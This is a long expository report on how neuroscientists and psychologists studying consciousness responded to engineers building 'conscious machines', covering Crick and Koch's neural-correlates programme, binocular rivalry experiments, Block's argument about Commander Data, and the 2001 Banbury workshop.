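# How Neuroscience-Led Consciousness Science Received the Builders of Conscious Machines

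## Two research communities and their different aims

Consciousness is subjective experience, such as seeing, feeling pain and wondering, which stops in dreamless sleep and returns on waking. Two groups of researchers have studied it since the 1990s. The larger group, mostly neuroscientists and psychologists but also many philosophers, looks for its basis in human and animal brains. Their field is called consciousness science. The smaller group consists of engineers and computer scientists who try to build consciousness, or at least parts of it, into robots and software. Their field is usually called machine consciousness or artificial consciousness, and this report calls them "builders".

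Researchers trying to build conscious machines read the neuroscientists' work closely. It is harder to establish how neuroscientists viewed the builders' work, partly because the two groups used the word "consciousness" for different purposes.

### How consciousness became a respectable subject

When psychology began as a discipline, Wilhelm Wundt in Germany and William James in the United States put consciousness at its centre. In 1913 John Watson proposed that psychologists should study only observable stimuli and responses. His movement, behaviourism, kept subjective experience out of the laboratory for much of the next half-century. The cognitive psychologists who replaced the behaviourists studied information processing and mostly did not study experience, as LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) relate in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness*.

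The revival is usually dated to 1990, when Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch complained in a paper that most work on mind and brain did not refer to consciousness. They called for a search for its neural correlates, which researchers now define as the smallest set of neural events jointly sufficient for a specific conscious experience. Seth, He and Hohwy (2015), in the *Editorial* that opened the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, treat that paper as the rebirth of the field. They also credit functional brain imaging, which let researchers observe living brains during different experiences, and the interest of Gerald Edelman, another Nobel laureate.

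LeDoux and colleagues think this story starts too late. They trace the groundwork to studies of neurological patients between the 1950s and the 1970s, one of which clearly shows how the field gathers evidence. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people apparently blind in part of the visual field, yet some of them guess correctly about objects there far more often than chance allows. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz, who named this condition blindsight, gave such patients "commentary keys" to press after every guess, indicating whether they had consciously seen the object or were answering on some other basis. The guess measured what the brain could do with the stimulus. The key press was a report, meaning anything a subject says or signals about an experience. These patients could guess correctly while reporting that they had not consciously seen the object.

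Researchers still usually rely on subjects' reports as evidence that an experience occurred. Most experiments have used the contrastive method, which compares conditions that are alike except that the subject consciously perceives a stimulus in only one of them. Subjects therefore have to report whether they perceived it. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) lists this dependence on report among the method's main limitations, and adds that the subjects have typically been neurotypical human adults.

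Consciousness science gained respectability slowly and is still not fully accepted. According to *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness* (2022), directly studying the first-person perspective could once limit a scientist's career, and the search for correlates gave researchers a safer way to approach the subject. In *20 Years of ASSC*, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau (2017) still described a taboo on the "c-word" in the United States, where colleagues admitted that they kept their students away from consciousness meetings for fear of hurting the students' careers. Even at the 2023 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, which draws tens of thousands of people, only 92 abstracts contained the word "consciousness", against 4,297 with "behavior", according to Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) in *Consciousness science*. Concern about their field's standing plausibly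 gave researchers some reason to keep their distance from projects that looked more speculative than their own, though this is a conjecture about motive.

### The founding of the ASSC

The same worry about standing shaped the field's main learned society, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), which dates its founding to 1994. Its first executive board, formed in 1996, consisted of Bernard Baars, William Banks, David Chalmers, Stanley Klein, Thomas Metzinger and Patrick Wilken. Chalmers and Metzinger are philosophers. Baars is the psychologist behind global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized unconscious processes. Banks and Wilken oversaw the first full conference, held in Claremont, California, in 1997, according to the program of a later meeting (ASSC, 2013).

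In the mid-1990s, a series of large meetings in Tucson, Arizona, brought together Crick, Edelman, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and many others, and gave consciousness research prominence. According to Lau, some participants wanted a new society because they also wanted a more conventional academic platform, driven by empirical research from mainstream neurobiology and psychology. Chalmers was among those who would have preferred to keep a single meeting. Two decades later, Lau still heard members of the society dismiss a weak talk over coffee by saying it should have been at Tucson.

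The society's stated purpose does not exclude machines. It promotes rigorous research into "the nature, function, and underlying mechanisms of consciousness", and lists its members' fields as cognitive science, medicine, neuroscience, philosophy and "other relevant disciplines", which would have to include engineering and computer science. In practice, the society gave priority to brains. Its second conference, in Bremen in 1998, took neural correlates as its theme, according to Metzinger's archive page for the meeting. The ASSC's *Past Leadership* list and *About Us* page show 29 people who served as president from 1997 to 2026, of whom seven are philosophers and the rest are neuroscientists or psychologists. None of the leading builders appears among them or among the board members listed there.

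*Neuroscience of Consciousness* has been the society's official journal since 2015, and its founding editors were more explicit about scope. Seth and colleagues counted computer scientists among the people doing consciousness science, and they invited modelling papers that had clear relevance to the biological basis of consciousness in humans and other species. Builders could therefore submit work on a machine that helped readers understand brains, but they would have had to publish elsewhere if the machine was interesting only in its own right.

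### The builders and their machines

Builders had their own reasons for building. In a conference tutorial the engineer Igor Aleksander (2004), in *Models Consciousness*, gave two. One was practical: to get from machines some of the competence that living things owe to being conscious, for instance in a robot exploring Mars alone. The other was to investigate "what it is to be conscious" with the clarity that engineering demands. A few years later Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, reviewed the whole field from the inside, as a computer scientist at the University of Essex who worked on one of its largest projects. Between them the two surveys cover the people who matter most here:

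- Igor Aleksander, at Imperial College London, built simulated neural networks meant to satisfy five conditions for being conscious.
- Stan Franklin, at the University of Memphis, wrote IDA, a software agent that found new postings for US Navy sailors and had an architecture modelled on Baars's theory.
- Owen Holland, at Essex, led work on CRONOS, a robot with a human-like skeleton and muscles, and on a simulation of the robot that was to act as its model of itself.
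- Pentti Haikonen designed a neural architecture with emotions and inner speech, and was still implementing it when Gamez wrote.
- Antonio Chella built Cicerobot, a museum guide in Agrigento, Sicily, that checked its camera image against the image its internal 3D simulation had led it to expect.
- Aaron Sloman, at the University of Birmingham, worked on computational models of emotion.
- Murray Shanahan, at Imperial College, built a controller based on the global workspace that let a simulated robot rehearse an action before taking it.

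Aleksander's method shows how much a builder's approach could differ from a neuroscientist's. He observed that psychologists shun introspection, but he considered it perfectly good for developing designs. He wrote down five features of his own experience: being in the middle of a world "out there", imagining, attending, planning, and having emotions that affect decisions. Then he asked what mechanisms could support each of them. For the first he drew on neurophysiology, citing thirteen studies, many of them on cells whose firing depends on where the eyes or head are pointing. His procedure did not include the comparison on which consciousness science rests, between a subject who reports an experience and one who does not.

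Those thirteen citations follow the usual direction of influence. Gamez writes that models in machine consciousness often start from experimental psychology and neuroscience, but that the fields generally overlap little. The two exceptions he names are the Darwin robots that Jeffrey Krichmar built with Edelman and the simulations by the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues.

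### Four aims under one name

"Machine consciousness" covers several quite different ambitions, and a neuroscientist could welcome one while thinking another absurd. Gamez sorted them into four.

The first aim is to make machines that show the outward behaviour that accompanies consciousness in humans. Programs that compete to pass for human in conversation are an example. The mechanism doesn't matter for this aim, so an enormous lookup table would do in principle. Researchers trained on blindsight had good reason to be indifferent to such machines, since they had seen how much people can do with a stimulus they deny experiencing. Weiskrantz was wary even about monkeys, whose visual consciousness he found "easy to accept, but not to prove".

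A second aim is to reproduce cognitive characteristics of consciousness, such as imagination, emotion or a model of the self. Gamez's examples include a 2005 experiment by Tom Ziemke and colleagues with a small simulated robot. They evolved one part of its neural network to avoid obstacles and another to predict the next sensor readings. Then they "blindfolded" the robot by replacing its sensor readings with its own predictions. It moved much as it had before, although the activity inside the network was very different. One can call this imagination in a thin sense without supposing that the robot experienced anything.

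Other researchers copy an architecture that, according to some theory, causes or correlates with human consciousness. Builders and neuroscientists came closest to each other in this work. In 1998 Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux simulated a global workspace performing the Stroop task, in which a person must name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Easy versions of the task needed only local, specialized processes. The conflicting version required sustained activity in the workspace, with error correction from systems for vigilance and reward. The model yielded predictions about what brain scans should show during effortful conscious tasks, which made it useful to experimenters. According to Gamez, Dehaene's group had little interest in the other three aims.

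The last aim is to make a machine that really has experiences. The biophysicist Rodney Cotterill hoped that CyberChild, a simulated infant, might have them. It had a stomach, a bladder, pain receptors and a network of brain areas, each with twenty neuronal units. It died if its blood sugar reached zero, so its survival depended on making its needs known to a human operator. Cotterill planned to look for conscious behaviour in the infant and trace it to neural correlates in the simulation, and he did not rule out that real experience would arise.

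A single machine can serve several aims at once. Gamez credits IDA with the first three, and reports that Franklin thought it unlikely that IDA had real experiences but did not quite rule it out. A question such as "do you take machine consciousness seriously?" is therefore nearly useless, because the same person could answer yes about the model and no about the experience. An objection may also apply to only some of the aims. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers Chinese questions by following rules without understanding a word, and Gamez points out that this argument applies only to the fourth aim.

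### Simulating consciousness and having it

Much of the disagreement over the fourth aim concerns the difference between a simulation and an instance. A simulation reproduces how a thing behaves or develops, while an instance is the thing itself. Gamez gives the example of a computer that models the price of gold without containing any gold. Searle drew a similar distinction in 1980 between weak AI, where the computer is a tool for studying the mind, and strong AI, where the suitably programmed computer literally is a mind. By analogy, weak artificial consciousness means simulating processes linked to consciousness to understand them, and strong artificial consciousness means making a machine that has experiences.

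A simulation of gold contains no gold, but a program that simulates an adding machine really does add. Consciousness is more like addition if functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of, which implies that a machine with the right organization would be conscious. Milinkovic and Aru, in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, describe the computational version, in which any system that preserves the right information processing could in principle be conscious, even with no biological tissue. A functionalist can still deny that a given robot is conscious, on the ground that it has the wrong organization. And a neuroscientist who rejects functionalism can use computer models every day, as a meteorologist uses models of storms.

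### What counts as reception

Consciousness scientists could take notice of the builders by inviting them to speak, publishing or citing them, writing papers with them, testing their ideas on brains, funding them, or arguing against them. Some of these require much more commitment than others. An organizer who invites a speaker gives up half an hour of program time, whereas a scientist who co-writes a paper puts their name to the work, and a laboratory that runs an experiment has to devote staff and equipment to it.

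Each kind of evidence also needs careful interpretation. Gamez's review appeared in *Consciousness and Cognition*, which Baars and Banks edited together for more than fifteen years, according to a biography of Baars on the site *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*. Both men were founders of the ASSC, so the space their journal gave builders was a real but modest form of reception. Holland's 2004 grant of £500,000, the largest that Aleksander listed, came from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, so it is better evidence of engineers' interest than of neuroscientists'. In 2003 Dehaene and colleagues compared a workspace simulation with human subjects on the attentional blink, the brief lapse in which people miss a second target that closely follows a first. This is good evidence that neuroscientists valued simulation, but because they had built the model themselves,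 it doesn't show what they thought of the builders' models.

Arguing against someone belongs on the list because it takes work. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) disputes the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He concludes that artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, though more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. His rejection is a considered one because it addresses a specific assumption, gives a reason, and indicates what would make him reconsider.

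Neglect is hard to interpret because it leaves no written explanation. A neuroscientist who never mentions Aleksander may have thought the work was poor, may never have come across it, or may have been running an experiment to which it had no relevance. A scientist can also reject the idea that a machine is conscious while neglecting the builders' work. Cleeremans and colleagues state that there is nothing it is like to be AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and probably nothing it is like to be the language model GPT-5. Those are products of AI companies, and someone can hold a firm, well-argued view about them without having read a paper by Franklin or Haikonen. Showing that a scientist rejected the builders' work, as opposed to the general idea of a conscious machine, requires a passage in which the scientist discusses that work.

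## Crick and Koch's search for neural correlates, and why it began with brains

*Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 1990), which most people take as the start of the revival of consciousness science, discusses neurons, psychologists' models and, briefly, digital computers, but no attempt to build a conscious machine. Hardly anyone was trying to build one at the time, so the omission doesn't show what Crick and Koch thought of such work. The paper matters for the builders because Crick and Koch wanted evidence from recordings of the brains of people and animals, and much of the field went on to collect it.

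### The strategy of 1990

Crick and Koch thought scientists avoided consciousness partly out of habits left over from behaviourism and partly because they saw no useful way to approach it. They started from the observation that, at any moment, some of the active processes in a brain correlate with what the person experiences and others do not. Someone trying to recall a grandfather's first name becomes aware of the name but has no access to the search that produced it. To find what distinguishes the two kinds of process, Crick and Koch asked four questions about the neurons whose activity goes with consciousness: where they are, whether they belong to a particular type, what is special about their connections, and what is special about the way they fire.

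Crick and Koch also assumed, tentatively, that seeing, feeling pain and other forms of consciousness share one basic mechanism or a few. If so, understanding one form would take scientists most of the way to understanding the rest, and they could start with the easiest. Crick and Koch chose vision, and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and personal. They chose it because the visual system, unlike language, is fairly similar in humans and the higher primates. Psychologists and neuroscientists had also done a great deal of experimental work on vision, and it looked simpler than self-awareness.

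Crick and Koch postponed many questions. They declined to define consciousness, because a premature definition would mislead, and put off asking what it is for. They treated self-consciousness as a special case that could wait, and also deferred volition, intentionality, hypnosis and lucid dreaming. They set aside the question of whether two people looking at the same red thing have the same experience, though they hoped that knowing the exact neural correlate of seeing red would one day help answer it.

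Crick and Koch assumed that the higher mammals have some of the essential features of consciousness, though not necessarily all. It follows that language is not essential. Without this assumption, a recording from a cat or a monkey would not be evidence about consciousness. They thought it unprofitable to argue yet about octopuses, fruit flies or nematodes, and added that consciousness probably correlates to some extent with the complexity of a nervous system. They did not include machines among either the creatures they presumed conscious or the doubtful cases.

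The paper also offered a hypothesis about how separate groups of neurons come to act as a unit. Different areas of the brain process an object's colour, shape and motion, yet people see one object. Crick and Koch proposed that attention makes the relevant neurons fire in near-synchrony, probably 40 to 70 times a second, and that this rhythm loads the object into short-term memory. Their best evidence came from the visual cortex of cats, where two neurons about 7 millimetres apart fired more synchronously when a single bar moved past than when two shorter bars did. Koch later wrote that he and Crick no longer thought the rhythm necessary for consciousness. He said so in an invented interview that forms the final chapter of his 2004 book *The Quest for Consciousness* and that the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science printed.

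The strategy outlasted the hypothesis, and its target became more precise. Koch's abstract for a 2000 workshop, *Towards the Neuronal Correlates of Consciousness*, called concentrating on the neural correlates the "speediest way" to measurable progress. Looking for the smallest sufficient set of neural events excludes whatever merely keeps the system running. Crick and Koch had already complained in 1990 about the traditional view that consciousness depends on an activating system in the midbrain, which they compared to mistaking a television's electrical supply for its characteristic part. Asking about one specific experience, such as seeing a face, directs the search away from wakefulness in general. The definition refers only to brains, so a robot without neurons has no neural correlates to find, whether or not it has experiences.

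In 1995, Crick and Koch reasoned that if consciousness serves planning, its neural correlates must have direct access to the front of the brain, where planning happens. In monkeys, no neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, send their output that far forward. Crick and Koch concluded that activity in V1 may be necessary for seeing but is not sufficient. Koch called this a modest but measurable step, and physiologists could check the claim.

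### What Crick and Koch wrote about machines

In their 1990 paper, Crick and Koch described computers as a bad influence on psychology. They had tried to map psychologists' models onto the brain and found this less useful than they had hoped. They blamed the "pernicious influence" of the von Neumann computer, the standard design with a central processor and a separate memory. Psychologists drew boxes labelled "files" and "CPU", which nobody could easily translate into neurons, because computers depend on precisely coded pulses and there was no convincing evidence that brains do. Crick and Koch's complaint was about how psychologists borrowed from engineering, not about whether a computer could be conscious. They still thought one such model, in which the brain is a hierarchy of largely parallel processors, was almost certainly along the right lines.

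Crick and Koch also argued in the paper that nobody can work out the inside of a very complex system just by varying its inputs and watching its outputs, because many different internal designs could produce the same outputs. They had psychology in mind, but the same reasoning limits what anyone can learn from a machine that behaves as if it were conscious. Its design is only one of many that could produce the behaviour, and the brain may use another.

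Koch went much further in his 2004 chapter, where he said that he was a professor of engineering as well as biology and did think about artificial consciousness, by analogy with neurobiology. He dismissed the Internet as a candidate because it had never shown any purposeful large-scale behaviour that its programmers had not designed. He thought a robot was a better candidate, and imagined one with a planner that represented its surroundings, its own body and relevant memories, and that learned to connect events with good and bad outcomes. If heat lowered the robot's supply voltage, a high temperature would matter to its well-being and no longer be an abstract number. Such a robot, Koch wrote, "might have some level of proto-consciousness". He thought its designers would find it easiest to give it something like a childhood, in which it stumbled around and learned the consequences of its actions.

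Several builders were working on machines of roughly this kind, and Koch did not mention them in the chapter. He did explain why he could not have said whether they had succeeded. He and Crick had devised a rough test for consciousness in creatures that cannot describe their experiences. The experimenter makes the animal hold back an instinctive response for a few seconds. Fast, automatic systems work only in the present and cannot bridge the delay, so an animal that manages without long training must be using a planning system, which in humans goes closely with consciousness. Koch considered the test good enough for sleepwalkers, monkeys, mice and flies. He would not extend it to machines, because a test that separates reflexes from consciousness in living things need not do so in a device with a different design and origin. In 2004, then, Koch could imagine a conscious robot but had no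 way of recognizing one. (He became much more negative about computers after adopting integrated information theory.)

### Binocular rivalry in monkeys

The experiments that best fitted the program show each eye a different image. When one eye is shown a horizontal grating and the other a vertical one, people see one grating for a second or so, then the other, and so on, rather than a stable mixture. The images themselves don't change, so any neuron whose activity rises and falls with the alternation must be following something other than the stimulus, which makes this an unusually clean form of the contrastive method.

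Crick and Koch described early versions of the method with macaque monkeys in 1990, and the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues developed it over the following years. The experimenters first teach a monkey to signal which of two pictures it sees, using one key or lever for each. They show the pictures one at a time, so they know the right answer. Then they show both pictures at once, one to each eye, and the monkey's signals alternate between the keys. They compare the pattern of alternation with that of humans in the same situation. Finally, they record from single neurons that respond much more to one picture than to the other, and check whether each neuron's activity follows the unchanging images or the changing key presses.

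Whether a neuron follows the monkey's report depends on where in the brain it is. Researchers have detected no neurons that do so in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay station between the eyes and the cortex. *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* says that the proportion is low in V1 and its neighbour V2, higher in the intermediate areas MT and V4, and highest in the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. In 1996, David Leopold and Logothetis put the share in V1 and V2 at about one neuron in five. A year later, David Sheinberg and Logothetis found that about nine in ten neurons in and around the inferotemporal cortex followed the report.

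This fitted Crick and Koch's claim about V1, but human brain scans show activity in V1 that follows the alternation. *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network that predicts alternation rate* reports that where the brain resolves the rivalry is still an open question.

An engineer could repeat the experiment with a robot, using two cameras to supply the conflicting images. Networks that alternate between two states already exist. The overview *Introduction to Research Topic – Binocular Rivalry* describes one that Theodoni and colleagues adapted from models of working memory and decision making. The engineer could wire such a network to two keys, record every unit in it, and calculate the percentage of units in each layer that followed the key presses, and the results might even resemble the monkey's.

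The engineer could not repeat the comparison with humans, or at least could not draw the conclusion that Crick and Koch drew from it. They wrote that monkeys and people gave fairly similar results, so it was reasonable to assume that the monkey was aware of the changing percepts. People know from their own experience that the picture changes. The monkey's key press counts as a report because the monkey has a visual system much like theirs and behaves as they do in the same situation. If a robot's alternations matched human timing, that would show that its network had similar dynamics, but it would give no reason to think the robot saw first one grating and then the other.

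No-report experiments still need this step. *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli* (2020) describes an experiment on two monkeys that had never been trained to report what they saw. Each eye's image contained a small spot that jumped to a new position on every two-second trial, and the researchers used the spot the monkey looked at to infer which image it consciously saw. They tested this method on six people, who also pressed buttons to report what they were seeing. The inference matched the button presses 93% of the time on average, so human reports still indirectly supported the conclusion about the monkeys. The experiment also complicated the earlier findings, because neurons that respond to faces carried information about the suppressed picture as well as the one the monkey consciously saw.

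### The case for starting with humans and animals

As rivalry illustrates, a report is evidence of an experience only if the one who makes it is already known, or assumed, to be conscious. Weiskrantz could learn from his patients' commentary keys because nobody doubted that the patients had experiences. A program can also print "I saw it," but without that background the words are not informative. The contrastive method can therefore find which processes go with consciousness in a conscious subject, but it cannot establish that a subject is conscious, which is a strong reason to begin with people.

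In Engineering & Science, Koch reasoned that because he is conscious, other organisms are more likely to have feelings the more similar they are to him. Monkeys, dogs and cats are similar in that they share our descent and the basic structure of our brains. Bees have only about a million neurons, and about them, he wrote, "we just don't know". He thought the argument lost its power for machines because their design, origin and form are so different.

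The argument from kinship is weak because it does not specify which similarities matter. Koch himself asked whether the cerebral cortex was really necessary and warned against being a "cortical chauvinist". A functionalist would go further and allow that a machine could resemble us more than a bee does in the respects that matter. Kinship explains why neuroscientists felt safer with monkeys than with robots, but it does not count against a robot that shares whatever turns out to be important.

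Researchers also prefer animals because they can record from single cells, alter genes, and disable a group of neurons to see whether a behaviour that seems to need consciousness disappears. In one kind of experiment that Crick and Koch described, cats received the same visual signals while awake and in dreamless sleep. Most neurons in V1 responded in broadly the same way, but those in the lower layers were often much less active during sleep. Such access is a poor reason to prefer brains to machines, though. Koch complained that electrodes could record from about a hundred of the cortex's billions of neurons, when he wanted ten thousand or more at once, whereas a builder can record every unit in a simulated network and change any of them at will. Animals have the advantage only because experimenters already accept that a cat's consciousness differs between waking and sleep.

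The medical argument for starting with brains is harder to dispute, because no robot project could promise anything as immediately useful. Crick and Koch noted that in 1990 doctors had no reliable way of telling whether a patient under modern anaesthesia was unconscious, since the drugs often included muscle relaxants that stopped the patient from moving. Koch later hoped for a "conscious-ometer" to use with premature babies, people with severe dementia, and patients too badly injured to signal. Some of this is now possible. Francken and colleagues count among the field's achievements the ability to use neuroimaging to diagnose residual consciousness in brain-damaged patients who cannot communicate.

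The program of a May 2000 workshop reflects these priorities. Koch organized the workshop with the neuroscientist Tony Zador at the Banbury Center of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness* (2000) lists 24 talks over five sessions. Leopold spoke on alternating perception, Itzhak Fried on single-neuron recordings in the human temporal lobe, and Melvyn Goodale on neurological patients who can act on what they do not consciously see. A few speakers took up theory, among them Giulio Tononi, who spoke on consciousness and complexity. None of the leading builders spoke, which is unsurprising for a meeting about animal models. A year later, Koch helped organize a workshop there to which they were invited.

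*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the two theories in monkeys and mice. Koch and Tononi are among its authors.

### Block's harder problem

The argument from kinship doesn't settle whether machines are conscious. The philosopher Ned Block thought the difficulty was deeper than a lack of data. David Chalmers had used "hard problem" for the question of why a brain state feels the way it does, or feels like anything. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) described a further problem about other minds. His example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block stipulates that Data is a functional duplicate of a human at the level of common sense, meaning that his inner states relate to one another, to what happens to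 him and to what he does in the ways everyone knows human mental states do. For instance, something in him makes him moan when he is damaged. But he has nothing relevant in common with us physically, and his brain might consist of etched silicon chips. Block's argument has four steps.

1. Nobody has reason to believe that everything organized like us must share some deep physical property. So there is no reason to think that Data is impossible.
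2. Being functionally like us is a reason to think that a creature is conscious, but other facts can cancel it. Suppose that the state playing the role of pain in a duplicate were physically the same as the one that regulates the pituitary gland in humans, which nobody feels. The duplicate would function exactly as before, and the reason for thinking it conscious would be much weaker.
3. A fundamentally different physical make-up is not, by itself, a sufficient ground for believing that a creature lacks consciousness. The silicon gives some reason for doubt, but not enough to settle the matter.
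4. We therefore have no ground for rational belief either way, and we cannot even describe what such a ground would be.

Block did not claim to have proved the fourth step. He offered it as a premise that the first three should make obvious.

One objection is that similar effects have similar causes. Experiences help to cause our behaviour, so if Data behaves as we do, experiences should help to cause his behaviour too. Block answered with two computers that carry out identical computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid moving through pipes. The fluid causes the hydraulic machine's behaviour, but nobody would infer that the electronic one contains fluid.

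The argument applies to the search for neural correlates. If neuroscientists discovered that human consciousness consists in a certain kind of oscillation, they could reasonably call a silicon creature with the same oscillation conscious. But they would not know whether a functional duplicate without the oscillation was conscious, because their science would have been built on "us", a group in which Block included animals neurologically similar to humans. To find out whether consciousness can take a different physical form, researchers would need to include creatures with that form among their examples, and they would first need to know that those creatures were conscious.

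Block's conclusion applies only to people who think that consciousness is something real over and above its functional role as common sense describes it, and who also expect it to have a scientific nature. Someone who thinks that being conscious is just functioning in the right way can reply that Data is conscious and that no further fact is missing. Block allowed that people might one day find a kind of evidence they cannot now conceive of. He thought the problem also arose, in a more complicated form, for the octopus. His argument supports agnosticism about machines, so a neuroscientist could use it to justify starting with brains, but not to conclude that a robot has no experiences.

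### The builders' reply

The builders had their own reason for not waiting until neuroscientists had finished. Aleksander wanted the clarity that engineering demands, and Crick and Koch's 1990 theory illustrates why. To get a program based on it to run, a programmer would have to fill gaps that a reader can pass over. In the theory, attention selects an object, but Crick and Koch wrote that nobody yet knew exactly how. It might use a map of the most conspicuous places in the scene, but the map's location in the brain was unclear. The system then has to decide which neurons should fire together, which they thought was probably not easy. Finally, the rhythm activates short-term memory, an idea they found very attractive but had no experimental support for.

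Correlations can also fail to separate consciousness from the processes that accompany it. When someone consciously sees a word, they can usually remember it, think about it and report it. Comparing brain activity for seen and unseen words will therefore pick up activity connected with any of these, as well as activity that merely prepares the brain to see. *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness* notes that many researchers are aware of this contrastive method's shortcomings but few have made concrete attempts to go beyond it. In a working model, someone can remove the memory or the reporting and see what is left.

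But a programmer may fill a gap differently from the way the brain does. Researchers had reasonably modelled the alternation in binocular rivalry as a contest mainly between V1 neurons that each serve one eye. Logothetis and Leopold's recordings surprised them, as only an experiment on a brain could have. The builders' reply is therefore a good argument for weak artificial consciousness, in which models and experiments correct each other. Crick and Koch did not object to that approach, and they relied on a mathematical analysis themselves when they argued that a central feedback unit could quickly bring oscillating neurons into step. The reply gives much less support to strong artificial consciousness, because a program can run perfectly without answering Block's question.

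### What the field's experiments studied

Some of the best evidence on how the search turned out comes from *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database* (Yaron, Melloni and colleagues, 2021), a preprint that became an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022. It collected 412 experiments from 365 papers published between 2001 and 2019. In each experiment, the researchers interpreted their results in light of at least one of four theories. These were the neural version of global workspace theory; integrated information theory; recurrent processing theory, which locates consciousness in loops between higher and lower sensory areas; and higher-order theory, which locates it in the brain's representations of its own states.

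The methods show that these experiments used living subjects. The most common procedure was weakening a stimulus until people or animals could barely perceive it (22%), followed by masking a stimulus with another (18%) and stimulating the brain directly (17%). Other researchers compared waking with dreamless sleep, anaesthesia or disorders of consciousness. Yaron and colleagues coded the type of sample in every experiment, but their article does not give separate totals for healthy volunteers, patients and animals.

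Yaron and colleagues' selection criteria would almost certainly have excluded any experiment on a robot, so the absence of robots from their database is not a finding. They searched only journals classed under neuroscience, psychology or multidisciplinary science, and they dropped 1,961 papers whose abstracts mentioned no neuroscientific technique, such as brain scanning or recording from neurons. The database shows how neuroscientists tested theories on brains, but it cannot show whether any of them considered using a machine and decided against it.

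The experiments' reliance on report varied with the theory they supported. Subjects reported what they perceived in 58% of the experiments that supported workspace theory, 80% of those that supported recurrent processing theory, and all of the few that supported higher-order theory. But 85% of the experiments that supported integrated information theory used no report. Most of those compared whole states, such as waking and anaesthesia, which researchers largely assume differ in consciousness.

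Two decades of brain data had not settled much between the theories either. Only 15% of the experiments challenged any of them, and only 7% tested the predictions of more than one. Yaron and colleagues could predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory it would support, with about 80% accuracy against 68% by chance. When they combined all the reported brain areas, these covered almost the entire brain. Sorting the experiments by the theory they supported produced four different maps, so a builder who wanted to copy the neural correlates of consciousness in 2019 would first have had to choose a theory.

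## The 2001 Banbury workshop, where neuroscientists met builders

From 13 to 16 May 2001, a year after his workshop on animal models, Koch returned to the Banbury Center for a workshop called "Can a machine be conscious?" About a third of the speakers were engineers or computer scientists. A program, several abstracts, a participant's report and an account of the closing vote survive, and they give some idea of how the neuroscientists reacted.

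### Who came and who paid

Koch organized the workshop with Chalmers, Holland, the engineer Rodney Goodman and Jerry Swartz, whose Swartz Foundation paid for it. Koch was the only neuroscientist of the five, but organizing the workshop took more commitment than speaking at it as a guest would have.

The Swartz Foundation's program, *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), lists 19 talks by 20 speakers. One of them, the philosopher Eric Dietrich, wrote up the meeting in an AI journal editorial, *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?* (2001). He counted four philosophers, ten or eleven neuroscientists and psychologists, and six or seven AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, "depending on how you counted". Sorting the speakers by profession gives nearly the same result. The last column of the table shows which speakers wrote for a journal issue on machine consciousness that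 Holland edited in 2003.

| Profession | Speakers in 2001 | Wrote for the 2003 issue |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience and psychology (9) | Baars, Susan Blackmore, Axel Cleeremans, Dehaene, Chris Frith, Melvyn Goodale, Koch, Edmund Rolls, Tononi | Blackmore |
| Engineering, computer science and AI (7) | Aleksander, Franklin, Goodman, Jeff Hawkins, Holland, Demetri Psaltis, Luc Steels | Aleksander, Franklin, Goodman, Holland, Steels |
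| Philosophy (4) | Block, Chalmers, Andy Clark, Dietrich | None |

Only Koch, Tononi and Goodale had also spoken in 2000. Leopold and Fried, who recorded from single neurons, were not on the 2001 program. Several of the newcomers, such as Baars and Dehaene, had a general theory of consciousness, which a builder can try to implement in a machine. The experimenters who did not take part might have been less receptive to the builders.

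### What the speakers proposed

Some of the brain researchers addressed the workshop's question more directly than others. Koch's title was "From biological to machine consciousness", and Rolls spoke about neural network machines. Goodale compared the brain's two visual systems to teleassistance, in which a human operator picks out a target and a remote robot works out the movements. Frith's title, "The importance of other minds", and Dehaene's, on how the brain processes conscious and unconscious stimuli, look closer to their usual work, although a title is weak evidence of what someone said. Tononi, in *Recipes for machine consciousness*, treated the list of ingredients for a conscious machine as a test of how well anyone understands the brain.

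Tononi started from a theory of consciousness and asked what it required of a machine. In *(Autonomous robots) + (Dynamic environment) + (Intelligent control) = Consciousness?*, Holland and Goodman started instead from what a robot needs to cope. They observed that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be the ones they consider highly intelligent, so consciousness may be related to intelligence. In engineering, they argued, the most intelligent controllers keep a model of whatever they control, use it to predict what will happen, and adapt. They suggested that something in the structure of such controllers might make consciousness possible.

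They planned to begin with a simple robot that had a simple mission in a simple environment. They would then make the environment harder, step by step, and improve the robot's ability to build and use models so that it could keep up. Throughout, they would monitor its internal models for functions and malfunctions typical of conscious phenomena. They expected the decisive step to come when the robot's model of the world split into two linked models, one of the world and one of the robot itself. They speculated that the self model would turn out to be conscious.

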